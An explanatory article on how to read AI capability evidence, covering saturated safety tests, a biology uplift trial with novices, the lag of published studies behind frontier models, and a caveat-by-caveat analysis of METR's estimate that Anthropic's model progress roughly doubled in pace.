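Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored nearly 100% in AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, and that the newest models are beginning to exceed what those evaluations can measure.

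### Can affordable tests still rule out danger?

Ceilings are especially troublesome for safety tests. A developer may justify releasing a model by pointing to dangerous tasks it cannot do. This argument requires a test hard enough for the model to fail, and enough elicitation to make the failure convincing.

Such tests are becoming expensive. Having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, which would cost $160,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour if everyone succeeded. Higher rates, failed attempts and writing the tasks could push the total past $1 million. Lee calculates that a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 per person.

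New models may also pass a test before its designers have finished it. One pessimistic forecast is that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities. Anthropic has already had to rely on other evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the company's tests for automating AI research, Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague. They said no, but outsiders may reasonably want evidence from people who don't work for the developer.

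The argument about cost is weaker than the one about time. A million dollars is little for a company that trains frontier models. A safety test also doesn't need human timings if experts can agree that a dangerous model could do the tasks. Evaluators could give several models the same new, unsolved problems on the same day. This would remove the need for timings and the risk that later models had seen the answers. It works best in mathematics and programming, where solutions are relatively easy to check.

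When a model passes every available test, the tests no longer provide evidence that it is safe, but they don't show that it is dangerous either. In biology, part of the missing evidence is what people can do in a laboratory with a model's help, and measuring that requires a trial with people.

### A laboratory trial with mid-2025 models

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial from June to August 2025. They gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers chose 77 at random to use language models as well as the internet, and blocked the models for the other 76.

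Four people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). Two more successes in the first group would have put it ahead. The first group's success rate was 0.79 times the second's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

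Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect and a doubling, so the trial does not establish that the models helped or rule out a substantial effect.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. People with the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others. But the researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, and the difference in cell-growing success narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence favours a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely for these novices and these models.

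More skilled users might have got more from the same models. The participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the group with access never uploaded an image. But those who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial tested no models newer than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which became available only when it was more than half over. A later model that made fewer mistakes in choosing materials and DNA sequences might help much more, but it might not if manual skill is the main obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which is some evidence that manual skill is the main obstacle.

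### How far published studies lag behind

Published studies often test outdated models. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, collected studies that tested language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields. For 12,668 of these studies, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the best model tested with the best one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points and had widened by about 4 points a year. At a pace of 15 points a year, the median gap is about eight months of progress, and publication adds further delay.

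The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not state when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming the tests took place on the day of publication raised the median gap to 14.84 points, while assuming a year earlier lowered it to 3.83. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. Authors who record the date may choose their models more carefully, so the gap may be larger in the other papers.

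An old result can be accurate about the model tested but misleading when applied to AI in general. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts generalised in this way. Studies with negative conclusions had not tested models further behind the frontier than studies with positive ones, so there is no sign here that sceptics choose weaker models. The gap between the tested models and the frontier also doesn't prove any conclusion wrong, because a current model might fail the same test.

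Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, also found a widening lag, though they looked only at medicine and measured the lag in time. Across 11,628 publications, the average delay between a model's release and the publication of a study about it grew from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. The median randomised trial tested a 21-month-old model, and 62% of trials tested a model from a discontinued family.

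Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the trials' greater lag to the choice of model rather than to how long trials take. Among studies of model families still in development, trials lagged no more than other studies. But that group included only 22 trials, and a model may be discontinued during a long trial, so slow research could still explain part of the lag. Both papers may also overstate the lag where researchers wrote only "ChatGPT", since the product has run on several models.

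### Models the public has not seen

Even an up-to-date study of public models may lag behind the models developers have internally. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts, for instance, came from a model it had not released. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. It publishes estimates only for public models, needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation, and skips some releases. After its May update, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still had no estimates.

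Versions with the same name can differ too. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is for an early version. AISI tested two versions, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks.

Estimates can be roughly adjusted for unreleased models. If horizons double every four months and the best private model is three months ahead of the best public one, its horizon would be about 1.7 times as long. This adjustment raises the estimate of current ability but doesn't change the estimated pace of progress, unless the delay before release is growing or shrinking. Assuming a much larger hidden lead would be a mistake without results that someone outside the company can check.

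### Forecasts that proved too low

Experts have often underestimated how much models would improve on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In its 2022 tournament, experts put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and the strong forecasters put it at 2.3%. Models reached gold-medal level in July 2025. One such surprise proves little, because an event with an 8.6% chance happens about one time in twelve.

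Forecasts made by extending a trend line can also be too low. In February 2026, AISI estimated that time horizons on its cybersecurity tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

Forecasts of the laboratory trial were too high. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to complete the core sequence, but only 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the group with models did. Past underestimates of test scores are a reason to expect higher scores than the median expert predicts, but a much weaker reason to raise forecasts of what people will achieve with the models.

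## Weighing the caveats in one full case

A published claim usually needs several of these checks. For example, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase probably came from using AI in its own research and development (R&D). The first claim is about pace and the second is about cause, so some caveats affect only one of them.

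### What METR did and found

METR's staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal records of benchmark scores, computing power used to train models, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published report.

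The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes almost as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

METR also judged, from everything it saw, that the current pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, says that most of the team, but not all, held this view.

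Several other estimates are available. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives an earlier figure from Anthropic, Bot Mutiny gives one that includes other developers' models, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how the result depends on assumptions about task difficulty:

| Analysis | New pace divided by old pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier figure, published with its model Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
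| METR's main analysis, which adds newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| The same comparison with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

Every figure is above 1, which suggests some acceleration. But the analyses share much of their data, so they are not independent evidence.

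### Caveats about the size of the speed-up

AECI covers tasks with clear instructions and results that a program or a language model can grade. METR acknowledges that this selection of tasks may exaggerate the models' general improvement, though nobody has measured by how much. METR also mentions evidence that AECI has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. The caveat therefore limits the claim to well-specified tasks but doesn't change the figure of 1.9.

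Outsiders cannot check most of the tests behind AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, explains that Anthropic's index combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, with Epoch AI's public data. One faulty test among so many is unlikely to have produced the result, but a fault shared by many could have. Few results link the internal and public scores, so it would be a mistake to compare a gain in AECI points with a gain on the public index.

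The largest measured uncertainty comes from the scale. Like the public index, AECI depends on assumptions that determine how much each rise in score counts. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it excludes this source of uncertainty. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the choice of scale matter more.

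The choice of starting date can raise or lower the ratio. If Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, even an ordinary pace afterwards would look like acceleration. METR lists this as a possible reason why its estimate is too high. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits that explanation, but METR says the difference could also arise because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If a slow start explained the whole difference between 1.9 and 1.4, a more typical earlier pace would have been about 36% faster than the one METR measured.

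On the other hand, progress may have been unusually fast during part of the earlier period. Epoch AI attributes an acceleration in AI progress to reasoning models. If their arrival also temporarily boosted Anthropic's scores before October 2025, the earlier pace would look faster than it usually was, and 1.9 would be too low.

Catching up with rivals can also look like acceleration. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had been lagging before Claude Mythos Preview, and that the model's high scores might be a fluke. Suppose the best models in the industry gain a steady 14 points a year. One company starts level with them but gains only 11 points a year for two years, which leaves it 6 points behind. In the third year it gains 20 points and draws level. Its pace that year is 1.8 times its earlier pace, although the frontier has not sped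 up.

This is a reason not to apply the 1.9 to AI as a whole, but it does not make the claim about Anthropic false. The effect is also temporary. Claude has since taken first place on the Artificial Analysis ranking, so if Anthropic's scores keep rising at the faster pace, catching up will no longer explain that pace.

The newest models in the analysis are unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Adding new unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Including them makes sense because the claim is about how fast Anthropic is improving its models, not what customers can buy.

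The scores of the extra internal models also help to rule out a one-off jump. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that scores jumped once, with Mythos, and then rose at the old pace. But outsiders cannot run the internal models, and Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to them. Although METR's analysis is independent, it uses Anthropic's own scores.

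### What the redactions change

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

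The redactions should not move the estimate either way, because Anthropic would probably have protected its training secrets whatever METR had found. The hidden evidence might not settle the matter, although thezvi believes METR is hinting at a stronger case than it could publish. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to fit it together.

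Some findings depend on the hidden evidence more than others. METR could publish the AECI estimate and its interval, but readers have to rely much more on METR's judgement for the share of the acceleration due to AI and for the finding that no major obstacle is likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. METR is not confident in the second finding, because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

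Anthropic had reasons to prefer both a high figure and a low one. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress may attract investors. But it had also set itself an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research, and a lower figure would help keep it below that threshold.

Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the figure just below 2 and considered a higher one plausible. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible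 that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public figure was therefore probably too low.

METR also has its own interests. It acknowledges that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to AI companies. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. These are good reasons to want a second assessment by someone else, but they don't show which way any bias would go.

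### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

Such estimates are often too high. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, though METR describes the trial as a snapshot of the tools of the time. The Decoder reports that in March the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was four times for Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

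Part of the difficulty is working out what the question means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one interpretation of the earlier figure, that Anthropic would do equally well without any AI if its technical staff could each do four hours of work in every hour. The article calls a benefit that large very unlikely. METR (2026) warns in its own survey of AI use that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

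Even an accurate estimate of 12 times would not mean that the company was moving 12 times as fast. If AI makes a share *f* of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, and the steps have to happen one after another, the overall speed-up is:

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/12)

The result is 1.1 if AI speeds up 10% of the work, about 2 if it speeds up 55%, and 5.7 if it speeds up 90%. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate of 1.9, but also with much smaller and larger ones. METR calculated its estimate from benchmark scores, so the polls don't affect it and are evidence only about the cause.

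### What caused the speed-up

METR subjectively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is much more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR had access to Anthropic's data on this compute. If training compute tripled every year both before and after October 2025, that growth could explain much of the progress in each period, but not why progress became faster.

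METR's finding rules out training compute as an explanation for the acceleration, but it does not refute the economists Imas and Garicano, who think other inputs may explain much of it. A company can also spend more on staff, data and the computing power for experiments.

Some of METR's own evidence supports explanations other than AI. One Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa, and METR believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that AI had let them try far more ideas. This is a plausible way for AI to speed up research, but it doesn't show how large the effect was, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

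The two explanations also overlap. If Anthropic buys more computing power to run its research agents, an economist might count this as higher spending, while METR might count the result as help from AI.

Percentages can make the disagreement look sharper than it is. Suppose hiring alone would have made progress 1.3 times as fast and AI alone 1.46 times, so that together they made it 1.9 times as fast (1.3 × 1.46). AI alone would have produced 0.46 of the 0.9 increase, or about half. But removing AI would reduce the pace from 1.9 to 1.3, erasing two thirds of the increase. Both figures are correct, so anyone who says "80% is due to AI" needs to explain which comparison they are making.

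None of this affects the estimate of 1.9, but it matters a great deal for forecasts, because a boost from faster hiring will fade when hiring slows, while a boost from AI could grow as the models improve.

### How to combine the caveats

Faults that share a cause should count only once. Anthropic's slow start, its catching up and the lower figure for all developers may all reflect a low earlier pace. Lowering the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4 for the slow start, and then by the same proportion again for catching up, would give 1.03 and wrongly suggest that almost nothing had changed. The same rule applies to supporting evidence. The interviews and the Slack polls both depend on the impressions of Anthropic's staff, so they are not independent confirmations.

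Two faults of unknown size that push an estimate in opposite directions should widen its range, even if they leave the best guess unchanged. Suppose a slow start makes the ratio too high by up to 0.5, and a temporary boost from reasoning models makes it too low by up to 0.5. The middle of the range is still 1.9, but the true value could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.4.

Assuming the worst about everything at once overcorrects. The bottom of the confidence interval is 79% of the main estimate, and the lowest result from other difficulty assumptions is 58% of it. Multiplying 1.9 by both gives about 0.87, which would mean progress had slowed. That is possible, but it requires both bad luck in the scores and the least favourable assumption, which is less likely than either alone.

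Finally, a caveat that would apply to any result can't help us judge whether this one is right. Benchmarks would differ from real work even if METR had found a ratio of 1 or 3. That difference limits what the result means, but it is not a reason to think the true ratio is lower. The objection about Anthropic's slow start is more informative. If it is right, the ratio should be smaller when the analysis includes other developers, and METR found that it was.

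### Three ways to word the conclusion

**Too strong:** "METR has shown that AI is now improving itself twice as fast as it was a year ago."

**Too weak:** "METR relied on benchmarks and secret evidence, so nobody can say whether Anthropic's progress has sped up."

The strongest claim the evidence supports is that Anthropic's models have probably improved faster on well-specified tasks since October 2025 than before. METR's best estimate is about twice as fast, but the true figure could be anywhere from slightly faster to about three times as fast. Help from AI is probably a major cause, although outsiders cannot check how much it contributed.

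Each change to the strong version has a specific reason:

| Too strong | Better wording | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "has shown" | "best estimate" | The result depends on an assumed scale and on scores that outsiders cannot check |
| "AI" | "Anthropic's models" | METR studied one company, which may have been catching up |
| No limit on the tasks | "on well-specified tasks" | AECI says little about open-ended work |
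| "twice as fast" | "from slightly faster to about three times as fast" | Other assumptions about difficulty give 1.1 to 2.9 |
| "than it was a year ago" | "since October 2025 than they did before" | METR compared two periods, not two dates |
| "improving itself" | "help from AI is probably a major cause" | People still direct the research, and other inputs grew too |

The weak version presents doubt about the size of the speed-up as doubt about whether there was one. All the published estimates are above 1, and the redactions did not remove the main estimate. The better wording still includes "probably" because the lowest estimates are close enough to 1 that chance could explain the difference.

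New evidence could justify changing the wording again. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress. If that analysis included the scores and dates of the unreleased models, outsiders could recalculate the ratio with different starting dates and scales. They would still need data on staffing, spending and AI use to judge the cause.
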